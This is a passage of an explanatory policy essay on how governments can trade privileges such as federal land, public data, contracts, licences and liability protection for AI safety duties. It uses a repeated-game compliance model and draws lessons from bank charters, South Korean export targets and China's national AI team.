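# Trading government privileges for AI safety obligations

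## What governments can offer AI firms and what they can ask in return

AI companies want things that governments own or control, such as land, electricity connections, public records, contracts, permission to sell, and protection from lawsuits. A government can grant these without conditions, or only to companies that agree to make their AI systems safer or let officials examine them. The United States attempted such a bargain in January 2025, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build data centres capable of producing the most advanced AI models.

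A company that won a site would still pay for everything, including the market value of the lease and new clean power. It would also have to follow government security standards for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief could copy and run. It would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, to help officials evaluate the models developed or run at the site. And it would have to take part in recurring assessments of what those models meant for national security.

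President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, allowed loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites for private developers.

The site in this example is a privilege, meaning a benefit that a state grants to some firms and can withhold from others. The security standards and the evaluations are safety obligations, meaning duties to reduce or reveal the risks of an AI system. Conditionality means granting a privilege only to firms that accept and fulfil stated duties. When privileges are conditional in this way, the government has leverage, which is the power to change a firm's conduct by offering a privilege or threatening to withdraw it. Firms can also influence governments. Capture occurs when public rules or decisions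 are consistently steered toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. A government that badly wants data centres on its soil or the best models in its army runs some risk of capture, especially when it deals with frontier developers, the few companies that build models at or near the highest current level of ability.

### Rules, bargains and threats

A government that wants safer AI can pass a general rule instead of bargaining. For example, it can require every company above a certain size to test its models before release, and fine those that don't. Such a rule is useful because it binds even firms that dislike it.

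Governments can also pressure companies informally. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* describes how governments can "jawbone" AI providers by using the threat of regulation or lost benefits to get changes that no law requires. The organisation considers the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House secured from AI companies in 2023 a form of informal influence, but does not call them coercive.

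A conditional benefit differs from a threat because a firm that declines it is no worse off than before. A company that turned down a lease under Executive Order 14141, for example, would still have been free to build on private land under ordinary law. But when a "voluntary" request comes from an official who also decides on a company's export permits, the company cannot be sure that refusing will leave it no worse off. Written terms also help, because the firm, a court or a voter can check the government's requests against them. The distinction becomes less clear once a firm depends on a privilege. If the government cancels a contract that brings in a tenth of a company's revenue, it is formally ending a benefit, but to the company this will feel much like a fine.

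Governments often choose a bargain over a rule because they can act without a new statute. Executive Order 14141 relied on leasing powers that agencies were to confirm they already held, and its timetable called for winning proposals by the end of June 2025, less than six months after the signature and faster than most legislatures move. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, adds a political reason. He observes that policymakers in Washington now see AI mainly as a race with China and have little appetite for mandates, whereas senators can support a reward without arguing for restrictions on American companies. He also thinks that rewards can influence firms abroad. When the United States gave tax advantages to energy-efficient products, he writes, Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify.

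A developer that needs no federal land and sells nothing to the government can ignore an offer of privileges in exchange for safety duties. Careless firms also seem less likely to accept than careful ones, since the duties add the least work for companies that already perform most of them. Arbel concedes that positive incentives alone may not bring every firm up to a high standard, and in another piece on AI Frontiers, the site that published his essay, he argues that the government should also have the right to pause AI. A president can make the offer quickly by order, but the next president can revoke it the same way.

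### What each privilege could buy

The main privileges differ in what they are worth to a firm and in the duties that fit them.

| Privilege | What the firm gets | Duties a government could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Records that competitors cannot collect from the open web | Keep the data secure, accept limits on its use, let officials test models trained on it |
| Computing power and sites | Processor time, land, power connections, faster permits | Protect model weights, allow evaluations of models trained there |
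| Contracts | Revenue and a prominent customer | Test before delivery, report incidents, accept audits and limits on use |
| Licences | Permission to sell | Provide evidence of safety before sale, monitor and report afterwards |
| Liability protection | A cap on damages or a defence in court | Meet a stated standard of care, keep records, disclose known risks |

A licence is the privilege most like a general rule, because a firm cannot sell without one. Liability protection is the least like one, because a company may not learn what the protection was worth until somebody sues. Offering sites and computing power has a practical advantage for the government, which knows where the machines are and can write inspection rights into the lease.

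### Two proposals for AI

Arbel calls his approach "catalytic regulation", a set of rewards meant to push market forces toward safety. It includes tax credits for safety research, tax relief for customers who buy certified AI services, and a presidential medal. The closest part to a trade of privileges for duties is an "AI Safety Charter", which would give firms "demonstrating safety leadership" priority consideration in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance, and access to government datasets for safety research. He takes the idea from Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that used federal purchasing power to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

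The charter offers firms many benefits but specifies few duties. Arbel does not define safety leadership, say who would judge it, or explain what happens to a firm that earns the charter and then lets its safety work decline. He gives more detail about certification for the customer tax relief. It would cover properties such as resistance to adversarial inputs and safeguards against autonomous misuse, and officials would update the criteria once or twice a year. A similar certification could presumably work for the charter.

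Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, address a narrower concern. A company usually runs its most capable model internally before releasing it, and may increasingly choose to keep it internal, for example to speed up its own research. Laws that apply at public release may miss this stage. The group, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want companies to give selected government agencies information about these internal models: a description of each system's capabilities before staff start using it, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the rules on who may use the model and for what, and emergency plans.

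In exchange for safety obligations, the government could offer physical protection for data centres, threat-assessment teams and priority help during a security incident. It could also offer stable energy supplies, access to specialised databases for security vetting, land rights, regulatory exemptions and faster permits. The paper treats the exchange as a side issue and gives it about a page, but linking protection to disclosure is a good idea. Officials protecting a model may have to tailor the defences to what the model can do and how the company uses it, which gives the company its own reason to show them. Because disclosure is part of receiving the protection, a firm can't easily get the protection without it.

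AI companies have already asked for many of the privileges governments could offer. Stix and colleagues list requests from Anthropic for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, better security and quicker clearances, and from OpenAI for the freedom to train on copyrighted material and for work with classified datasets. It is less clear whether the companies would accept safety duties in return. When OpenAI proposed its own trade for its Stargate data centres, it offered commitments to local communities in exchange for faster approvals, according to Daniel Goetzel.

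### How to write the conditions

Governments have attached conditions to subsidies for decades, mostly in industries other than AI. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik (2023) compared ten such programmes. They call a subsidy conditional only if the government asks in return for something the payment does not itself encourage, such as higher wages or cleaner production. An export subsidy that produces more exports does not count, because the firm is only responding to the payment. By this standard, a tax credit for safety research is an ordinary subsidy because it directly rewards the research, while a land lease that requires model evaluations is conditional.

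Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions along four dimensions:

- **The behaviour the government wants.** They give four kinds: *access* (the public can obtain the product on fair terms), *directionality* (the firm works toward a social goal such as net zero emissions), *profit-sharing* (the state receives royalties or equity) and *reinvestment* (profits go into research or training).
- **Fixed or negotiable terms.** Some programmes apply the same requirements to everyone. Others settle them with each applicant.
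- **Risks and rewards.** Who pays if the project fails, and who shares the gains if it succeeds?
- **Measurement.** Are there criteria that somebody can check, and does somebody check them?

The safety terms in Executive Order 14141 were conditions on directionality, meaning they steered what companies did. The order also dealt with access by requiring data centre owners to plan to offer computing power to startups. It listed the terms but left the details of each company's agreement with the AI Safety Institute open to negotiation. The companies carried the financial risk and kept the profits.

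The order was weak on measuring safety. It set target dates for construction and required clean power that matched the data centre's consumption hour by hour, but on safety it required an agreement "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". That clause set no limit on a model's risk and no consequence for a bad result, so a company with a dangerous model could have met the condition in full.

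The German state bank KfW did better with buildings. It lent cheaply for energy-efficient construction and renovation, then forgave part of the loan only after experts had certified that the finished building met the standard. It forgave more for more efficient buildings, up to 40% for renovations. A government might similarly hold back part of an AI site's power connection until evaluators had finished testing the first model trained there. But a model's safety is harder to measure than a building's energy use. Arbel himself notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a developer can look safer just by building a more capable model.

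A condition can also be a plain prohibition. The US CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, limits how far recipients may expand chipmaking in "countries of concern", as Julia Pamilih points out in a commentary on the taxonomy. It is much easier to check whether a firm has obeyed that limit than whether it has kept a promise to be careful.

Vishnu Venugopalan, reviewing the 2026 journal version of Mazzucato and Rodrik's paper, concludes that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced. He contrasts KfW with an Italian regional subsidy that clientelism and, in some cases, organised crime undermined. His conclusion is a sensible reading of a handful of cases, but it does not rest on a measured effect. Mazzucato and Rodrik set out to describe the variety of conditions and did not try to establish what effect each one had.

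### Paying firms for what they should do anyway

Governments expect restaurants to serve safe food and don't give them tax credits for doing so. Similarly, if a company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company ought to prevent that at its own expense, and it seems perverse for the public to give it land, data or money in exchange.

Arbel's closest reply to this objection concerns the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for working on rare diseases. He says the companies were already rich, so the credit changed where they spent their next dollar, which solved an "allocation problem" rather than a financing one. He sees the same problem in AI. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, left the team with 1% to 2%. A tax credit could tip a research director's decision toward safety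 when assigning the next group of engineers.

This explains why a reward might work on a wealthy firm, but not why the public should pay for it. The OpenAI example also slightly weakens his argument, since a company that failed to keep one public promise may do the same with the next unless somebody is checking.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because they collect the profits while society bears the worst risks. In *Special Compute Zones*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues similarly that developers underinvest in defences against theft by state-backed hackers, because a developer that pays for them falls behind rivals that don't. Tying access to energy and permits to better security would make the spending worthwhile for all of them. A general rule binding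 every competitor would also solve this problem and cost the public less, so there is good reason to prefer one if Congress could pass it. The case for offering privileges therefore rests largely on Arbel's judgement that such rules are politically out of reach for now.

A government that gives a firm privileges should at least get something the firm would not have done otherwise, a test Mazzucato and Rodrik call additionality. One of Arbel's examples shows how hard this is to establish. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, exempts worksites in its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections, and Arbel reports that their injury rates are about 50% below industry averages. But OSHA reviews injury rates when it decides which sites to admit, so some of that gap, perhaps most of it, probably existed before the sites joined.

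The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for AI security research. Firms would qualify only if they spend more than they did the year before, publish their findings and maintain a public policy on managing the risks of more capable models. How much public money the spending rule saves depends on whether the credit covers a firm's whole research budget or only the increase. If a firm raises its spending from $100 million to $120 million, a credit on the whole budget costs taxpayers $30 million for $20 million of extra research, while a credit on the increase alone costs $5 million.

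The effect of a subsidy may also depend on which firm receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who compete to build a dangerous technology and divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that cared much more about safety than its rivals usually made a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that cared only somewhat more about safety often made a disaster more likely. A plausible reason is that the subsidy lets the favoured firm compete harder, and its rivals then cut back on safety to keep up. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that a charter rewarding "safety leadership" could increase the risk of disaster if the leader is only slightly ahead.

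## When a privilege gives the state bargaining power

A firm that accepts a privilege in exchange for a safety duty must still decide each year whether to perform the duty. Performing it costs money, and skipping it puts the privilege at risk only if the government notices and acts. We can use a simple repeated-game model to calculate how much a duty can cost before a given privilege is no longer enough reason for the firm to perform it.

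### A model of the firm's choice

The model has five quantities:

- V is what the privilege is worth to the firm each year.
- c is what the duty costs the firm each year.
- δ (delta) is the weight the firm gives to next year's money. At 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today.
- p is the probability that the government detects a breach.
- q is the probability that the government, having detected a breach, withdraws the privilege for good.

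An honest firm accepts the bargain if the value of the privilege minus the cost of complying (V − c) is at least as large as its outside option, which is what it could get without the bargain. For a company offered a public site for a data centre, the outside option is the profit from building on private land. A firm that plans to cheat will accept a less valuable privilege, because it doesn't expect to comply. A government can therefore learn little from a long list of signatories about how many will comply.

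Take an outside option of zero, and suppose a firm that has accepted is tempted to skip the duty for one year. It saves c immediately. With probability pq it loses the privilege from next year on, and with it a net benefit of V − c a year. In today's money that lost stream is worth (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)(V − c), which adds up to δ(V − c)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 this is nine years' worth of net benefit. The firm keeps its word if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

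c ≤ pq · δ(V − c)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

c(1 − δ) ≤ δpq(V − c)

and moving every term with c to the left gives

c(1 − δ + δpq) ≤ δpqV

so the most expensive duty that the firm will actually perform is

c = V · δpq/(1 − δ + δpq)

The threshold is the same whether the firm plans to cheat once or every year, because it faces the same choice in each year that it still holds the privilege.

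The table gives the largest duty for a privilege worth 100 a year. The last two columns each change one assumption. In the first of these, the firm cares much less about the future. In the second, the firm could earn 40 a year without the privilege, so V − 40 replaces V in the formula.

| Chance that a breach ends the privilege (pq) | δ = 0.9, no outside option | δ = 0.5, no outside option | δ = 0.9, outside option of 40 |
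|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 33 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

If half of all breaches end the privilege, the government can get a duty that costs the firm most of what the privilege is worth. It can get a duty that costs only about 8 if one breach in a hundred ends the privilege, and the firm will not carry out a more ambitious agreement.

Impatience reduces the duty a state can impose almost as much as weak enforcement does. A developer that fears losing a race this year may care little about a benefit it would enjoy in five. The same is true of a privilege that might disappear anyway. If there is a one in four chance each year that a new government will scrap the scheme, a δ of 0.9 works like one of 0.675, and the largest duty at pq = 0.5 drops from 82 to 51. Executive Order 14141, which Trump revoked after six months, would have had this problem if companies had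 expected the revocation.

The model describes a reluctant firm that cares only about money. Real companies also have employees who believe in the safety work and customers who would leave after a scandal, and a government can add fines. These make honesty more likely than the table implies, but a government that relies on the privilege alone should expect roughly this pattern.

### The cost of waiting

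The cost of a duty, c, includes the salaries of safety staff and, if officials must test a model before release, the revenue the company loses while it waits. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $400 million a month, and testing delays one such release a year by two months. The delay costs up to $800 million a year, less whatever the company saves by not running the model for customers. The contracts that the Pentagon gave four AI developers in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. On these invented revenue figures, c exceeds V, so a frontier developer should decline the bargain even if inspection improved.

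The same test would cost each firm much less under a rule that applied to all of them, because customers would have no faster rival to switch to and most of the revenue would arrive two months late rather than be lost.

Some duties cost little more than the paperwork. For example, a developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities only has to send the results to an agency, though it may worry about leaks. Governments can attach very expensive duties to a licence to sell, because the licence is worth the firm's entire profit from the product, but they usually can't attach such duties to a modest grant.

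### When the government needs the firm

The value of q, which has been fixed so far, depends on how much the government would lose by withdrawing the privilege. An army might build its planning software around one company's model, and an inspector might then discover that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. Cancelling the contract would leave the army without working software for a year, so officials would have a strong reason to settle for an apology and a new timetable. The company can foresee this when it decides whether to run the test.

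With p at 0.5 and certain withdrawal, a privilege worth 100 supports a duty of 82. If the government carries out its threat in only one case out of ten, the figure falls to 31. Hiring more inspectors could then raise it to at most 47, even with perfect detection.

Economists call this problem renegotiation. After a breach, both sides may do better by repairing the bargain than by ending it, and the prospect of repair weakens the threat meant to prevent the breach. Renegotiation favours whichever side would lose less from a complete break. If the army can't replace a supplier, that side is probably the supplier.

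A milder penalty can work better here. If the government suspends the privilege for one year after every detected breach, and p is 0.5, the largest duty is again 31, the same as under a permanent ban imposed one time in ten. Officials who know they would balk at imposing a permanent ban lose nothing by replacing it with a suspension they are willing to impose. A second supplier also helps, because it gives the government its own outside option. Dealing with many firms at once helps too, because letting one off teaches the others to expect the same.

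### Who gains power after the deal

Bargaining power shifts as the parties invest. Hold-up occurs when one party has spent money that it can't recover elsewhere and the other uses this to demand better terms. Hold-up favours the party that can still leave the deal with little loss.

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, Raymond Vernon built a theory of relations between multinational companies and host governments on this idea. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises it. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so governments compete for it with generous terms. After digging the mine, the company cannot move it. Local firms meanwhile learn the business and become possible replacements. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the mine. Vernon called this shift in bargaining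 power from the firm to the state the "obsolescing bargain".

The theory fits mines and oil wells better than factories. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power helped explain the outcomes, but power had no built-in tendency to move to the state in manufacturing. A manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology gives the government a continuing reason to treat it well.

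Sometimes the firm ends up stronger. Eden and colleagues cite a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government had the most power when the companies first entered, because they wanted access to Mexican buyers. The carmakers gained power once they had built ties with local suppliers and dealers. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling investments and getting help from the US government. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation with the help of political allies it had cultivated at home and abroad, while Anaconda, which had no allies inside Chile, got none.

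An AI data centre resembles the copper mine. The owner can move the chips, with some trouble, but not the building or the power connection, so a government that leases out a site should gain bargaining power once construction ends. A contract to supply a model to a government looks more like the Mexican case. The company can quickly move its engineers to other work, while the agency has trained its staff and adapted its systems to one product. A government that wants safety duties in a supply contract should get them in writing before it becomes dependent on the product. It has more time to negotiate these duties when it leases out a site.

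Firms anticipate hold-up and protect themselves. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, describe one remedy, an investment treaty that stops the host country from changing the terms of an agreement. They also point out that the threat of hold-up gives a company reason to influence the country's politics by any means available, which can lead to regulatory capture. A long lease with fixed terms would reassure an AI company as a treaty would, but it would also stop the government from adding a test for a danger nobody knew about when the parties signed. A clause that lets an agency update the tests, but caps the delay and cost they can impose, seems a reasonable compromise.

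### Bank charters and risk

Banking offers a rough test of the claim that firms behave better when they have a valuable privilege to lose. A bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, which a government can revoke. American charters were lucrative for much of the twentieth century because regulation restricted new banks and capped the interest banks could pay depositors.

Deposit insurance gave banks a reason to take more risk. If an insurer charges every bank the same rate regardless of risk, a bank's owners can make a risky loan, keep the profit if it succeeds and leave the insurer with much of the loss if it fails. Yet the American scheme worked well for most of its first fifty years, and serious trouble appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, hypothesized that the trouble came late because competition had made bank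 charters less valuable, so banks had less to lose and took more risk.

In his 1988 working paper of the same title, Keeley followed 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He estimated the value of their charters by comparing the market value of each company's assets with the value in its accounts. Companies with more valuable charters took less risk and held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. Banks became riskier as their charters lost value.

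This is what the model predicts when V falls, but it doesn't prove the model is right. A well-managed bank may have both a high market value and safe loans, whatever its charter is worth. Other shocks in the early 1980s could also have hurt banks.

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return but pays the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank invests prudently when the extra profit from one period of gambling is smaller than the chance of failure multiplied by the discounted value of its future profits. This is the same inequality as c ≤ pq · δ(V − c)/(1 − δ), with the gambling profit in place of c on the left and the chance of failure in place of pq. In the model, the regulator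 always closes an insolvent bank, so q is effectively 1, which is an optimistic assumption.

Their most useful result for AI is that an expensive safety rule can encourage the behavior it is meant to prevent. Regulators commonly require banks to hold more capital, so that owners lose more of their own money when a gamble fails. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces the future profits that make a charter worth protecting. For banks that care enough about the future, the lost profits outweigh the extra capital at risk, and a stricter requirement makes gambling more attractive. Safety duties on AI firms have a similar drawback. A firm that loses its privilege loses V − c, the privilege's value minus the cost of the duty, so a more expensive duty gives the firm more reason to cheat and less to lose if it is caught.

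As a remedy, Hellmann and colleagues propose a ceiling on deposit rates, which limits competition and keeps charters valuable. They show that a ceiling combined with a capital requirement can always improve on a capital requirement alone. The United States had abolished its ceiling, known as Regulation Q, before the savings and loan crisis, which cost an estimated $180 billion. But while the ceiling was in place, American banks that couldn't compete on interest competed by giving away toasters and opening branches, which used up some of the profit. Liberalisation lowered the value of charters, but it also gave banks new ways to gamble, as the same economists observe of East Asia, so the effect of charter value is hard to isolate.

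An AI licence would raise a similar problem. If any competent developer can get one, competition may leave each licence worth little more than the normal profits of the business. Limiting the number would make licences valuable enough that holders would follow the rules to avoid losing them, but customers would pay more and holders would have a strong interest in keeping newcomers out.

Later evidence complicates the banking story. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) used 2007 and 2013 data on listed American bank holding companies and found that financial markets rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest. One possible reason is that investors expected the government to rescue a very large bank rather than let it fail. If so, even a very valuable charter might not restrain its owner, because q would be close to zero.

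### Export targets in South Korea

During South Korea's industrial boom, the government held nearly every advantage in the model. Park Chung Hee took power in a military coup in 1961 and nationalised the banks within months. His government then decided which companies could borrow and on what terms. According to Amsden (1989), in *Asia's Next Giant*, favoured firms got long-term loans at interest rates below inflation, so they repaid less in real terms than they had borrowed. In return, they had to perform, above all by selling abroad.

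K-Developedia, a Korean archive on economic development, describes how the system worked. Firms forecast their exports for the coming year, and the government added up the forecasts to set a national target. The president chaired monthly meetings where officials and business leaders compared results with the targets. An exporter that submitted a letter of credit, a promise of payment from a foreign buyer's bank, automatically qualified for a cheap loan. Between 1966 and 1972, the interest rate on these loans was up to 17 percentage points below the general rate. The loans' share of all bank credit rose from 4.5% in the early 1960s to 13.3% between 1973 and 1981.

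The cheap export loans alone would fail Mazzucato and Rodrik's test for a conditional subsidy, but the wider bargain passes it. A company that exported well could also get permission to enter or expand in profitable industries at home, and protection from imports while it did so.

Amsden argues that many poor countries subsidised industry, but that Korea stood out by demanding something in return, while Turkey and India mostly gave subsidies away. She based this on case studies of about 35 enterprises in industries including textiles, steel, shipbuilding and cars. In an essay for The American Prospect, she explains that she judged the enterprises by physical measures, such as the share of products that failed inspection and the amount of wasted raw material, because she thought return on investment was impossible to measure accurately. The enterprises generally performed well by these measures.

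She calls export targets the "sternest discipline" the state imposed, and says they applied to virtually all large firms, however good their political connections. A survey of exporters suggests that the targets forced firms to do things they would not have chosen. In 37% of the answers for 1976, firms said that targets had helped them raise production faster, and in 10% they said that targets had made no difference. In the other 53%, they named a harm, such as lower profits, higher costs or sales diverted from the home market. Firms put up with these harms partly because import barriers let them charge high prices at home.

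The rest of Amsden's account fits the model closely. Firms had poor outside options because the state controlled the banks, and illegally moving $1 million or more abroad carried a sentence of at least ten years in prison and possibly death. The government had good outside options because it usually licensed at least two firms in an industry, and when a badly run company went bankrupt, it could hand the factories to another. Shinjin outsold Hyundai in the 1960s but failed in the 1970s, and the government transferred its holdings to Daewoo. South Korea's current programme for home-grown AI models keeps some of this approach by periodically dropping the weakest teams.

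But punishment was selective. Amsden concedes that the government had "undoubtedly" bailed out most of its friends at least once, and that the buyers of failed firms were typically friends too, but she maintains that the favoured companies still had to perform. Kang (2002), in *Bad Loans to Good Friends*, argues that money politics was extensive throughout the high-growth years and that political considerations, not economic ones, dominated policy. If he is right, loyalty and donations to the ruling party may have protected a firm about as well as exports did. A government that can withdraw credit from a firm for missing a target can also withdraw it for supporting the opposition. That would be political coercion, the use of privileges to win compliance on matters other than the stated public purpose.

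Economists also dispute how much the incentives contributed to growth. K-Developedia notes that exports were already growing fast before the government began promoting them more seriously in 1964, and it cites research showing that subsidies to individual exporters were about as large in the 1950s as in the 1960s. It also reports another explanation, that exchange-rate reform ended the easy profits from privileged access to foreign currency. If so, businesses turned to exporting because their outside option had got worse. Nathaniel Lane, an economist at Oxford, describes a wider disagreement over whether industrial policy helped or harmed growth in Asia. Amsden's case studies can't settle it because they don't show how the same firms would have done with the loans but without the targets.

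Even if the Korean system worked as well as Amsden believed, AI safety lacks its main advantage, which is that exports are easy to count. A foreign customer pays for the goods, a bank handles the payment and a customs officer records the shipment, and the customer has no reason to help deceive the exporter's government. A catastrophe that didn't happen leaves no such record. A model may pass its tests and still be dangerous, and a careless developer can go for years without an accident. Audits and protected whistleblowers can raise p, but probably not to the level Korea achieved with exports.

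The state therefore has good reason to ask for duties that leave a similar record, such as delivering a model for testing thirty days before release, even though a company can deliver a dangerous model on time.

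## Access to public data: China's national AI team

China's government has offered favoured AI companies access to public data and systems since 2017. On 15 November of that year, the Ministry of Science and Technology launched the country's AI plan and announced that four private companies would build "open innovation platforms", according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a bulletin from the American technology trade association USITO. Each platform gives smaller companies datasets, software and other resources for one field of AI. The four companies were Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, which Meng and Dai's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’* described as China's first national champions in AI. The ministry added SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, in 2018.

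Members gained the backing of national and local governments, which gave them access to regional projects and public data. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists what governments opened to the first five members.

| Company | Field | What governments opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Autonomous driving | Space to test vehicles |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure, for monitoring and upgrades |
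| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech and language | The judicial system |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

Tencent worked with a Shenzhen hospital centre to screen residents for diabetic eye damage. iFlytek helped Shanghai's courts modernise how they handle cases, and supplied voice recognition for high-school oral exams in ten provinces. A rival could not collect most of the data from these projects from the web.

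Ten more companies joined in August 2019, bringing the total to 15. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* lists their fields, including basic software and hardware (Huawei), video sensing (Hikvision), finance (Ping An), education (TAL) and smart homes (Xiaomi). The other five were Yitu, Megvii, MiningLamp, JD.com and Qihoo 360.

### What the companies owed in return

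The written terms are in China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019), which came out almost two years after the first four companies joined. The ministry gave each company four tasks:

- carry out research in its field together with universities and other companies
- turn the results into products
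- share test datasets, models and software with the public
- help small companies and entrepreneurs develop and test their own products

None of these tasks concerns safety. The document later includes one sentence instructing companies to follow the national AI governance principles and develop "responsible" AI. Those principles, which a government expert committee had issued two months earlier, call for AI systems to be safe and controllable. But neither document sets a test that systems must pass or lists incidents that companies must report.

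Each company also has to write an annual report, which a provincial science department examines and forwards to the ministry. The ministry can close a platform if the company can't carry out its duties or if the platform "produces a negative effect on society". The second ground is broad enough to cover a dangerous product, but officials would first have to learn of the danger, and the company writes the annual report itself. The provincial departments are supposed to alert the ministry to problems, but they are also supposed to promote the platforms' technology, which gives them a reason to overlook some problems.

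Hospitals, courts, police forces and city governments supplied public records to companies through their own projects. The ministry didn't control this data either, and didn't promise companies any in its guidance. It could close Tencent's platform, for example, without stopping a hospital from sending Tencent more scans. A firm that neglected its duties therefore risked losing an official title and perhaps some goodwill, but not necessarily the data.

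The duty to share is a real condition by Mazzucato and Rodrik's test, because access to public records doesn't by itself encourage a company to give tools to its competitors. But the duty may not have changed much, since DigiChina observes that the platforms resemble those of leading AI companies elsewhere and would probably have appeared without central planning.

### What government data is worth to a firm

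The best evidence on the value of the data comes from facial recognition, where companies need enormous numbers of face images and the police have them. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched for them in about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted the software that each firm registered with the industry ministry and used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

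The three economists compared firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, such as a city police department. Comparing these firms with firms that won no contract would have been misleading, because the winners were older and richer. The economists called a contract "data-rich" if the surrounding prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Of the 919 firms, 387 had a data-rich first contract and 532 had a data-scarce one. The economists measured how much each group's output changed after the contract, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the extra data.

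Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2% over the number before the contract. It also led to 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups of firms had followed similar trends before their contracts. The commercial effect persisted when the economists left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, left out firms working for governments in their home province, or accounted for the contract's size and the area's wealth.

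Companies also seemed to know that the data was valuable. More of them bid for data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices, apparently willing to give up some revenue to get the data or something that came with it.

These results call for caution because the economists inferred access to data from the number of cameras and did not see what each firm received. Their neural network identified the intended customer with a median accuracy of only 72%. Product counts don't measure profit, although firms with more software did have higher market values. The study covers police contracts rather than membership of the national team, so it can't show what members gained from their status.

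These firms probably gained more from the contracts themselves than from the data. In the three years after a data-scarce contract, firms released about 5.8 more commercial products, and a data-rich contract increased that gain by about a third. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but the comparison suggests that a police department could put more pressure on a company by cancelling its contract than by restricting its data.

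Data is also hard to take back, because a company that has trained an algorithm on a million faces keeps the algorithm after it loses access to the images. Beraja and colleagues attribute much of the commercial benefit of access to reusing what the company keeps. The threat to withdraw access therefore weakens once training is finished, unless the company needs a steady supply of new data. A government that wants safety obligations in return should secure them before it hands over the records, or keep the records on its own servers and let companies train there under supervision.

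The results might also apply to health records and satellite images, which governments hold and companies can't easily get elsewhere. They probably apply less to chatbots, whose developers train them mostly on web text. That could change, because China's 2025 digital plan calls for large labelled datasets in sectors such as transport, finance and health, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

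### What the police got out of it

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), shows that the government wanted these firms' technology in response to unrest. It combined the same kinds of records with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. Local public security agencies bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture. To check that unrest caused the purchases, the economists used weather conditions to predict where protests would occur, and found a similar effect.

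Facial recognition seems to have helped prevent protests. Some weather makes protests more likely, but it had less effect where the police already owned a lot of the technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases weakened the link between weather and unrest by about a quarter, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the other results.

The companies gained too. Two years after winning a first contract from a public security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a firm had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6%. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. The economists inferred the political motive from the timing of the purchases, and they do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. But in these contracts the state was trading data and money for political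 control, and a firm could fulfill its contract without making its software any safer for the people photographed.

### Where the safety duties come from

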